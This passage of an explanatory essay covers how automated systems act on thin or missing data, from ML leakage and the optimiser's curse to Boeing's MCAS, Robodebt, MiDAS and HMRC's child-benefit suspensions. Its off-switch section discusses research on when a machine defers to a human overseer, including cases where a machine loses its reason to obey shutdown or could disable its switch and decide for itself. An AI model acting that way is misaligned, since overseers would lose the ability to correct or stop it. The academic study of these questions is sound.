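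Testing mistakes can also make a model look better than it is. Leakage occurs when a model learns from information it would not have in real use. For example, one health study used patients' blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure. Duplicate records can also put the same case in both the training and test sets, and a developer can use later data to predict earlier events. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals come from reviews that looked for problems, so they do not give the error rate of science as a whole.

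Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars, all with their complete code and data released. Four claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and only those four had leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth. These figures are differences in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case where the event happened above a random case where it did not.

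Another of the 12 papers had no such error but tested its model on only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95 per cent interval from 0.66 to 0.95, so the test could hardly distinguish a mediocre model from an excellent one. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models.

Some types of leakage affect results much more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran the same analyses with and without deliberate errors on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the training and test data together, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed the AUC by less than 0.005. Trying several models and reporting only the best test result raised it by 0.040 on average. Individual cases can be more serious than these averages suggest. One of the civil-war papers went wrong through a seemingly minor error, filling in missing values in the training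 and test data together.

Choosing the model with the best test score overstates accuracy most when data are scarce. Suppose ten models are all 80 per cent accurate and a developer tests each on 200 cases. If their errors are independent, luck alone will lift the best score to about 84 per cent. With 20,000 test cases, the gain is less than half a point. In Roth's experiments, the benefit of picking a lucky random starting point vanished by 5,000 records. Developers with small datasets are therefore the most likely to get an inflated score. The common way of calculating a 95 per cent interval doesn't protect them, since in Roth's data such intervals contained the right value only about 55 per cent of the time.

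Random splits also hide changes over time, because they mix old and new cases in both the training and test sets. Roth found that random splitting added about 0.023 to the AUC on datasets that had changed over time, and almost nothing on the others. His datasets were all tables, and he leaves open whether the results carry over to images and text.

### Reading no record as no event

A database of fraud cases returns zero for a shop with a thousand checked payments and no fraud, and it also returns zero for a shop that nobody has checked. Computer scientists call the convention behind this the closed-world assumption, under which anything the database does not list as true counts as false. The assumption is reasonable for an airline's passenger list, because the airline decides who is on the flight, but a fraud database lists only the fraud that somebody noticed.

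How much an empty record is worth depends on how likely the event was to leave one. If a share $p$ of payments are fraudulent, people report a fraud with probability $d$, and nobody reports an honest payment, then

$$P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{no report})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Let $p$ be 20 per cent. If customers report seven frauds in ten, a payment without a report has a 7 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If they report only one in ten, the chance is 18 per cent. The bank from the earlier example, which refuses payments above 10 per cent, should accept the payment in the first case and refuse it in the second, but its database contains the same blank in both.

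Near-complete coverage can make the mistake harder to notice. Meng mentions American wage records that cover more than 90 per cent of the workforce but leave out federal employers. A program that searches them for a federal employee will find no wages. If it treats missing wages as unemployment, it will misclassify her, however complete the records are for everyone else.

Sometimes a system has no way to record the facts it is missing. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue that military targeting relies on what sensors can measure and discards the rest. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States sent Human Terrain Teams to learn about local culture, but in their account commanders largely set this work aside as remote surveillance took over. They concede that the lost knowledge may or may not have been crucial. In Laos during the Vietnam War, American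 sensors fed data on enemy supply routes to computers. The enemy easily fooled the sensors, so a quiet sensor could mean an empty road or an enemy who knew where the sensor was.

### Savings, sales and neglected data work

People who doubt the data may have reasons to keep quiet. David Parnas complained that colleagues on Reagan's missile-defence project told him its software could not be built but wanted the work to continue because it might fund good research. Lindsay sees the same incentives in military AI today. The benefits of a system go to a small group, its contractors and the officials who champion it, while the risks are spread among many other people. Outsiders also find the technology hard to assess, so they may not challenge a vendor's claim about its data.

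A savings target has a similar effect, because the savings from automation appear in the budget at once, while the costs of errors come later and often fall on someone else's budget. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde give the example of self-checkout machines, which saved shops cashiers' wages but then lost them money through maintenance, theft and dissatisfied customers. They also borrow the economist Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for a process that leaves no particular person to blame for a decision. A manager who won't be blamed has less to lose from poor data.

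In development teams, cleaning and documenting data tends to bring less credit than building models. In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked in high-stakes fields such as health and conservation. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", a problem that begins in neglected data and compounds as a project proceeds. This figure does not measure how common cascades are across the industry. Cascades give few early signs, and teams often discover them only when the system is in use, which helps explain why a doubtful dataset can reach deployment.

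### Fluent answers from thin evidence

A traditional statistical program, if asked for an interval, gives a wide one when it has few cases. A language model can sound equally confident whether its training text covered a subject a thousand times or once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects thin evidence to error mathematically. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. If a fifth of such facts appear only once in the training text, a model fresh from its initial training should get roughly a fifth or more of them wrong. Later training does not necessarily fix this, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess might be right.

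Readers have trouble judging from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be correct. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate this likelihood. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. The model therefore had some usable information about its uncertainty that its ordinary explanations did not convey.

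A high overall score can also hide thin evidence. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) retested Tabula-8B, a language model adapted to make predictions from tables. The model predicted strokes with 94.9 per cent accuracy, the same as answering "no stroke" for everyone. On 65 of 165 datasets, it did no better than always predicting the most common outcome.

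### When less data is enough

Sceptics can wrongly conclude that a developer has too little data if they count only the records collected for the task. A developer who starts from a model trained on other tasks, or generates examples by simulation, may need far fewer cases of her own.

Prior-fitted networks do this for tables. Their developers train them on large numbers of artificial datasets to teach them how columns tend to relate. A user then gives the network a small real table, and it predicts the missing outcomes without lengthy training on that table. Gorla and Puduppully credit these networks with strong results on small datasets, but found little sign that Tabula-8B had learned to generalise across real tables.

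Tabula-8B's developers trained it on about 4 million tables from the web and reported gains of 5 to 15 percentage points over rival methods when it had only a few examples. In the retest, its median improvement over always guessing the most common outcome was 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and slightly below zero on questions with several categories. The improvement was 32.6 points when the task was to place a number in the correct quarter of its range, but many of the best results came from stock prices, where other columns may have revealed the answer. Its training data already included the test cases for some of the highest-scoring datasets.

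A related model trained to follow general instructions, with no special training on tables, achieved 92.2 per cent of Tabula-8B's performance on the ordinary classification tasks. These results concern one fairly small model built on Llama 3, and newer general-purpose models may do better. But the results give a buyer reason to ask for a comparison with the simplest possible guess, and for evidence that the test was not in the model's training data.

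Simulation works best when people know the rules exactly. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell give chess and Go as examples, since a computer can play millions of games and label each result correctly. Engineers can also simulate a heat exchanger well enough for software to design one. Most real situations have no simulator this accurate. Parnas's objection to missile defence, that a simulated attack contains only the decoys its programmers thought of, applies here too.

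Borrowed knowledge mainly makes up for having too few cases. A prior-fitted network will learn from the bank's mislabelled frauds as readily as an older method would. The bank could estimate the true rate by investigating 400 randomly chosen payments. If that rate is 10 per cent, the estimate would be within about 3 percentage points of it, provided investigators could establish what happened in every case.

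## How a fixed objective turns a wrong prediction into a harmful action

A bad estimate of fraud costs a bank money only when the bank uses it to approve or refuse a payment. The cost then depends on the payoffs fixed beforehand, how many options the system compared, and whether anyone could intervene.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a correct action gains $B$, a wrong one loses $L$, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the action is correct with probability $p$, its expected payoff is

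$$pB-(1-p)L=(B+L)\left(p-\frac{L}{L+B}\right)$$

The payoff is positive when $p$ exceeds $L/(L+B)$. In the earlier fraud example, the bank's payoffs, measured against refusal and in units of ten, give $B=1$ and $L=9$, so a system should act only if the action has more than a 90 per cent chance of being right.

Suppose a bank gains 1 by approving an honest payment and loses 9 by approving a dishonest one. If a model gives a payment a 0.95 probability of being honest, the expected gain from approving it is $0.95\times1-0.05\times9=0.5$. But if the model lacks some facts, and only 60 per cent of such payments are honest, the average result is $0.60\times1-0.40\times9=-3.0$. Over 10,000 approved payments, the bank loses 30,000 instead of gaining the predicted 5,000.

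The error does damage only because it pushes the estimate over the threshold. If the model's estimate for the same payments had been 0.85, it would still have been 25 percentage points too high, but the system would have refused them and the bank would have lost nothing. The direction of the error also matters, because the bank forgoes at most 1 by wrongly refusing a payment but can lose 9 by wrongly approving one.

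The rule uses only the probability, not how the model arrived at it. It approves a payment at 0.95 whether the model based that figure on thousands of similar payments or extrapolated it from supermarkets to a new kind of shop. This is reasonable for a single yes-or-no decision, as long as the extrapolated figures are right on average. The strength of the evidence matters when the system compares many options or could find out more before acting.

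### Picking the option that looks best

A route planner or a targeting system may score hundreds of possible actions and take the one with the highest score. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described what they called the optimiser's curse, in which the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its score, even if every score is unbiased. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their examples and gives a short proof.

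If several options are all worth zero and each is measured with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest measurement averages 0.85 for three options, 1.03 for four, and 1.54 for ten. The best-looking of ten options therefore appears, on average, 1.54 better than it is.

For the general proof, write $v_i$ for an option's true value and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

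$$\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\geq\;\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i'}\;\geq\;\tilde v_{i'}-v_{i'}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than $i'$, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The estimates are unbiased, so the last expression averages zero, and the overstatement on the left averages at least zero.

If the ten options are equal, the system's choice makes no difference, and its owners merely expect too much. The curse does more harm when the system should have done nothing. Suppose each of ten possible actions would lose 1. A system that measures just one of them will score it above zero, and so act, about 16 per cent of the time. A system that measures all ten will score at least one above zero about 82 per cent of the time, because it has ten chances to make the error that leads to action, even though each measurement is just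 as accurate.

The overstatement shrinks when the options differ, because the best one is then easier to pick out, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) acknowledged an error in their simulation. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the system picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overstates the value of the option it picks by 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported.

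Errors that the options share also weaken the curse. If engineers overestimate the oil in a field, every drilling plan looks better, but none gains an advantage over the others. The error can still make every plan look better than not drilling.

Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what experience suggests about options of that kind, and moving noisy estimates further. In the example with ten losing actions, the highest estimate averages 0.54. If past experience puts such actions at −1 on average, and their true values vary about as much as the measurement errors, the system should move each estimate halfway to −1. The highest estimate then drops to −0.23, so the system does nothing. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this correction would come from. An owner with few records may have to guess them.

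### Learning from a fixed record

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Usually it can try a promising action and find out whether it overestimated the reward. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed record of past decisions, so it cannot test its estimates before deployment.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows how badly this can go with a choice among 1,000 actions. One action succeeds 99 per cent of the time and has 10,000 trials in the data. The other 999 succeed 1 per cent of the time and have one trial each. About ten of those will have succeeded on their only trial and so have a perfect average, while the good action will almost certainly have failed at least once. A program that picks the highest average will therefore nearly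 always choose an action that fails 99 per cent of the time, even if the data included another million trials of the good action.

They also prove a general bound on the loss. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of an option, $\hat f(x)$ its estimate, $x^*$ the best option and $\hat x^*$ the one that looks best. Then

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x^*)\leq\inf_x\big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\big)+\sup_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)$$

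The first term on the right is small if the program has at least one good option that it does not badly underestimate. The second term is the largest overestimate of any option, so a single bad overestimate makes it large. In the example, the first term is −0.01 and the second is 0.99, which add up to 0.98. This is exactly what the program loses by choosing an action that succeeds 1 per cent of the time over one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

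Buckman and colleagues argue that ordinary tasks resemble the choice among 1,000 actions with lopsided records. A program that chooses between two actions in each of 20 situations has more than a million possible policies, and most records come from people who followed a few similar policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which standard methods, trained on a fixed record, did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced it, and the gap widened with larger records.

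The usual correction is called pessimism. The program subtracts a penalty from each estimate and maximises what is left:

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ is large where the record has few examples. With 1,000 actions, a standard 95 per cent bound covering all of them at once subtracts about 0.02 from the well-tested action's average and about 2.2 from every other action's average. The program then picks the right action. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved that a method of this type is minimax optimal, meaning no other method can guarantee a better result in the worst case from the same data. Their proof does not require the record to cover every action well.

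Pessimism makes a program pass over good actions that people have rarely tried. One common version penalises any departure from past behaviour, however strong the evidence for it. Buckman and colleagues show that this version may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data, and that with a heavy enough penalty it imitates the people who made the old decisions. The penalty also has to vary between options, because subtracting the same amount from all of them leaves their ranking unchanged. Buckman and colleagues conclude that the best setting generally lies between no pessimism and full pessimism. Their experiments on a small grid world and four simplified Atari games support the theory, though the Atari results average only three runs each.

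These penalties allow for random error but not for bias. With 10,000 files from the bank whose customers miss three frauds in ten, a pessimistic program would allow a margin of about half a percentage point, but its estimate of the fraud rate would be 3 points too low.

### When asking is worth it

The system could also propose an action and let a person veto it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled when a machine that is trying to serve a person has a reason to allow this. A robot is considering an action that is worth an unknown amount $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action with probability $\pi(U)$. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

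$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Act at once | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 | 0.4 |
| Ask a perfect overseer | 0.6 × 2 | 1.2 |
| Ask an overseer who errs a quarter of the time | 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.7 |

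A perfect overseer blocks every harmful action, so asking her is worth 0.8 more than acting at once. If she errs with probability $e$, asking her is worth $1.2-2e$, which falls to 0.4, the value of acting at once, when $e$ reaches 40 per cent. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better to act without asking.

If the robot gives the action a probability $p$ of being good, and $p$ is more than a half, then with these payoffs asking is better than acting only when the overseer's error rate $e$ is less than $1-p$, the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking a perfect overseer and expects to do worse by asking an imperfect one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any payoffs.

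An overconfident robot has the same problem. Suppose it puts the probability that an action is good at 0.95 when the true probability is 0.60, and the overseer errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 1.8 and asking 1.7, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0.4 and asking 1.0. The missing facts led the robot to overestimate the action's safety and underestimate its need for the overseer.

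High stakes strengthen the case for asking. With the bank's payoffs of 1 and −9, a system that reports 0.95 should still ask any overseer who errs less than 32 per cent of the time. This assumes that asking is free and instant, but a bank that checks every payment would have to pay staff to do it and keep customers waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered an overseer who errs mainly when little is at stake. Their example of an unfit overseer is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car, who should not have a button that stops it. Designers can't solve the problem by making every machine extremely unsure, because one that is too unsure asks its overseer even when the evidence supports acting. In their simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence.

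### Unknown goals and unknown facts

The robot in the off-switch game has uncertainty about what the person wants, but a system with a fixed objective has uncertainty only about the facts. The arithmetic in the table is the same whether 0.6 is the chance that a customer wants an action or the chance that some trucks are military. But a customer usually knows what she wants, while an officer may have no better information about the trucks than the software has.

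Inverse reward design deals mainly with unknown goals. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who trains a robot to reach a target over grass and dirt, and who prefers it to stay off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so when the robot meets some, the objective as written gives it no reason to go around. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes the underlying difficulty: given what the designer wants, the objective she writes down is independent of the environment the machine will face.

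With inverse reward design, the robot treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer meant. There was no lava in training, so an objective that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot cannot tell whether the designer meant to penalise it. The robot samples a range of objectives compatible with the training and plans for the worst of them, so it avoids the lava. In another test, the robot's two sensors had always agreed in training. When one sensor classified some squares as the target and the other classified them as grass, the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

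The method worked less well when the robot first sorted the terrain into known types and evaluated only those labels. The software could then mislabel lava as the target, and uncertainty about what the designer wanted gave less protection against that error. Like pessimism, planning for the worst can also make the robot too cautious. It would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about such cases. They tested the method on simple grids, and it needs a set of candidate objectives that includes something close to the right one.

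When a machine lacks a relevant fact, it matters whether the person overseeing it knows that fact. The off-switch paper notes in a footnote that a robot with a perfect grasp of someone's goals may still lack "some key datum" that the person has, and so do something she knows to be disastrous. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) builds its model around this problem. The person and the machine share the same payoffs, but each sees only part of the situation. The machine can always leave the decision to her if she sees everything it sees, but it loses nothing by never asking her if it sees everything she sees. The drone's software therefore loses nothing by never asking the officer watching its images, unless she knows something it lacks, such as that it is market day.

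When a user and an assistant each know something the other doesn't, the assistant's best policy can be to ask the user only in some cases. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the available code is the old or the modern kind. The assistant cannot tell her which kind it is. All four combinations are equally likely.

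| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and agree on version 2, where it gains 2, for an average result of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. This second policy does better on average, but it sometimes causes harm that the user could have prevented, because old code loses 1 on version 2.

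Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or giving the machine less, can lead the machine to ask less often under the best policy. A designer therefore can't assume that a better-informed overseer will be consulted more often. Their model assumes a perfectly rational person, a single decision and no penalty for asking.

Several critics argue that the original result depends on the machine having the right model of the person. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programmer's error in the machine's set of possible goals can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. He prefers safeguards that depend on one small, verified component working. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that a machine might not value learning and, even if it does, might not learn what people want. *Human Control* (2023) proves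 that this type of machine will shut down when it should if certain conditions hold, including that it knows what the person observes. That condition fails in the officer's case because the officer knows about market day.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) partly supports the original argument. It finds that when the person is fallible, a machine must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, but uncertainty is not sufficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that their robot can learn about the goal only from the person. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

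### Boeing's MCAS

A system can make these mistakes without learning from data. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that Boeing installed on the 737 MAX, followed a fixed rule. The aircraft's larger, repositioned engines tended to push the nose too high in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without needing the pilots' approval.

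The rule relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty sensor gave too high a reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

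The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's majority staff, identified MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as a weakness. It also recorded that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for the system. According to AirInsight, an aviation site that quoted the report in 2020, Boeing expected pilots to cope with a wrong activation even though most of them did not know MCAS existed.

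One reading was not enough to justify acting, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in a million flights the nose rises too high 20 times, and the sensor wrongly reports this another 10 times. An alarming reading is then right only two-thirds of the time. If wrongly forcing the nose down does nine times as much harm as a correct intervention does good, the software should act only when the reading is at least 90 per cent likely to be right.

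A second sensor with the same failure rate would change the result. If the sensors fail independently, both will give a false alarm on the same flight about once in 10 billion flights, so when both report danger, the danger is almost certainly real. If they disagree, software with only those two readings cannot determine which is wrong, so it should leave the controls to the pilots. The pilots then lose its help on the rare flight where one sensor has failed and the nose really is too high. Ice or a maintenance error could also affect both sensors at once, and comparing them would then offer much less protection.

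The pilots could override MCAS, but unlike the human in the off-switch game, they could not veto its action beforehand. The software acted first, and the pilots then had to work out what had happened. The committee found that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, while Boeing's own test data showed a response taking more than ten seconds, Courthouse News reported. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that both crews faced a barrage of alarms and alerts before the crashes, according to Good Morning America.

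In the off-switch game, a robot should lower its estimate of an action's value when a person tries to stop it. The pilots knew from their other instruments and the view outside that something was wrong, and their efforts to raise the nose were evidence against what MCAS was doing, but MCAS had no way to use that evidence. After the pilots had corrected the stabiliser, the software could read the same faulty sensor and move it again.

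The Federal Aviation Administration required MCAS to receive data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service, as KSL's *US House report* noted. The redesigned software compares the two readings and does not act if they differ too much. It can act only once each time the sensors indicate a high angle, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

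The comparison improves the prediction, and the limits reduce $L$, the damage when the prediction is wrong. If a limit on the action cuts $L$ from 9 to 1 and leaves $B$ at 1, the threshold falls from 90 to 50 per cent. An action that is right 60 per cent of the time then gains 0.2 on average instead of losing 3.0.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee concluded that the crashes "were not the result of a singular failure", as Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*. Besides the software, it blamed Boeing's management for a lack of transparency and the Federal Aviation Administration for grossly insufficient oversight (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2020). The data MCAS lacked were available from a second sensor on every aircraft, which Boeing chose not to use for MCAS.

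## What happened when governments automated on poor records

Like Boeing, welfare agencies have sometimes automated decisions without using information they already had. In several cases, a court, an auditor or a public inquiry later examined the results.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services began it in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry. A person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme spread her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported while on benefit.

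Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing while she claims benefit for the other half. Averaging her annual income of 26,000 dollars gives earnings of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200. She had no earnings while claiming, so she was correctly paid the full 600 and owes nothing. But on earnings of 1,000 she would have been due only 200, so the calculation shows an overpayment of 400 dollars a fortnight, or 5,200 dollars over 13 fortnights.

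In general, let $b(e)$ be the benefit due on fortnightly earnings $e$, let $\bar e$ be the yearly average, and let $T$ be the fortnights she spent on benefit. Averaging adds to her true debt

$$\sum_{t\in T}\big[b(e_t)-b(\bar e)\big]$$

The sum is zero if she earned the same amount all year. But people usually claim benefit when their earnings have dropped, so $e_t$ tends to be below $\bar e$ in the fortnights when they claim, and averaging tends to produce false debts. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that stable earnings are especially unlikely among students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had noticed the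 problem in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that".

The department already had the fortnightly reports. Some may have been false, so a gap between them and the annual figure was a fair reason to ask for payslips, but the scheme treated the gap itself as a debt.

Appeal tribunals could cancel a debt, and they rejected averaging in many cases. The scheme continued anyway, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. It had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry by the financial regulator APRA. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that by then the scheme had raised \$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against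 more than 400,000 people.

The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government eventually refunded money it had collected and settled a class action. The \$1.73 billion covers debts that had no legal basis, but it isn't an error rate, because some of the people concerned may really have been overpaid.

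### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency automated findings of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, checked a claim's records for conflicts. According to the agency's *Full UA Fraud Audit Responses* (2023), the software could then open an issue on the claim, send the worker a questionnaire, and set the overpayment and the fraud penalty.

Fraud requires intent, which the records didn't contain. An employer's figures and a worker's can differ because the worker lied, because one of them made a typing error, or because they counted the pay from different dates. Only the questionnaire could have distinguished these cases, and a worker who didn't answer it hadn't admitted anything.

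MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state reviewed some of them and found that 93 per cent were wrong. The figure was much lower in a second review, which covered about 28,000 fraud cases from the same period and was still under way in May 2017. Of the cases it had checked that year, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5 per cent and confirmed the rest, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

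The 93 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all 53,633 cases. If the two reviews divided those cases between them, and the second review's early rate held, about 69 per cent of the fraud findings, which carried a penalty, were wrong.

By August 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency had finished reviewing its fraud determinations and was refunding more than \$20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In 2022, the state agreed to pay another \$20 million to settle a class action by people it had wrongly accused.

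### Britain's child benefit checks

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Entitlement normally ends after eight weeks living abroad, and HMRC wanted to stop paying people who had moved abroad without telling it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is the fullest official account of what followed.

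HMRC asked the Home Office to match child benefit claimants against airline passenger data. The data recorded journeys that people intended to make, so someone who cancelled at the last minute appeared to have left the country. One family had turned back because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border appeared never to have returned.

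HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where anyone lived. Its 2024 pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first checked each match against Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records of wages and tax, and dropped the case if the person was evidently still working in Britain. This removed 12 per cent of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence. It judged 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other child benefit enquiries.

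The experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout in August 2025. HMRC considered the PAYE check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The Home Office's search also covered the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, an unplanned change that HMRC discovered only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the matching more likely to flag a claim for a child born after the supposed absence.

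By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend. Staff could therefore have stopped each suspension, but without the wage records they had little to go on except the travel match.

The most widely reported figure for the error is 17,048 families, or 71 per cent. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that it came from an update from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee and counted people whose payments had resumed by the end of December. It overstates the number of entitled families. On 13 March 2026 HMRC told the committee that it had wrongly suspended payments to about 13,700 families, that about 9,600 were ineligible and that 500 cases were unresolved. On those numbers, at least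 2,800 of the families whose payments had resumed were not entitled to them. In April 2026 the National Audit Office reported that 59 per cent were eligible and 38 per cent were fraudulent or incorrect.

Those percentages could be too high or too low. After the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thought had probably lowered the standard of proof. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been entitled.

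HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October. It checked PAYE records for the open cases and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It apologised and offered compensation, but by April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants only £3,200 in total. When it restarted enquiries in March 2026, it took on 50 new cases a week, added ferry and rail data, brought back the early PAYE check, and gave families a month to respond before suspending anything.

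The last of these changes costs very little, because suspending payments at once instead of a month later saves only about four weeks' payments on each ineligible claim. At £27 a week for one child, that is roughly £1 million for the 9,000 ineligible claims in the first rollout, out of estimated savings of £60 million. To save that £1 million, HMRC suspended payments to about 14,000 eligible families. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that HMRC had argued in an internal document that suspension would prompt people to make contact.

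### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa uses automated checks to decide whether a person gets any money at all, whereas in Britain the automated match started an enquiry. In May 2020 the South African government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid 350 rand a month to adults who could not support themselves. Its social security agency compares each online application with tax, unemployment-insurance, student-aid and population records. It also checks the applicant's bank account, and refuses the grant if she has income or financial support above 624 rand a month.

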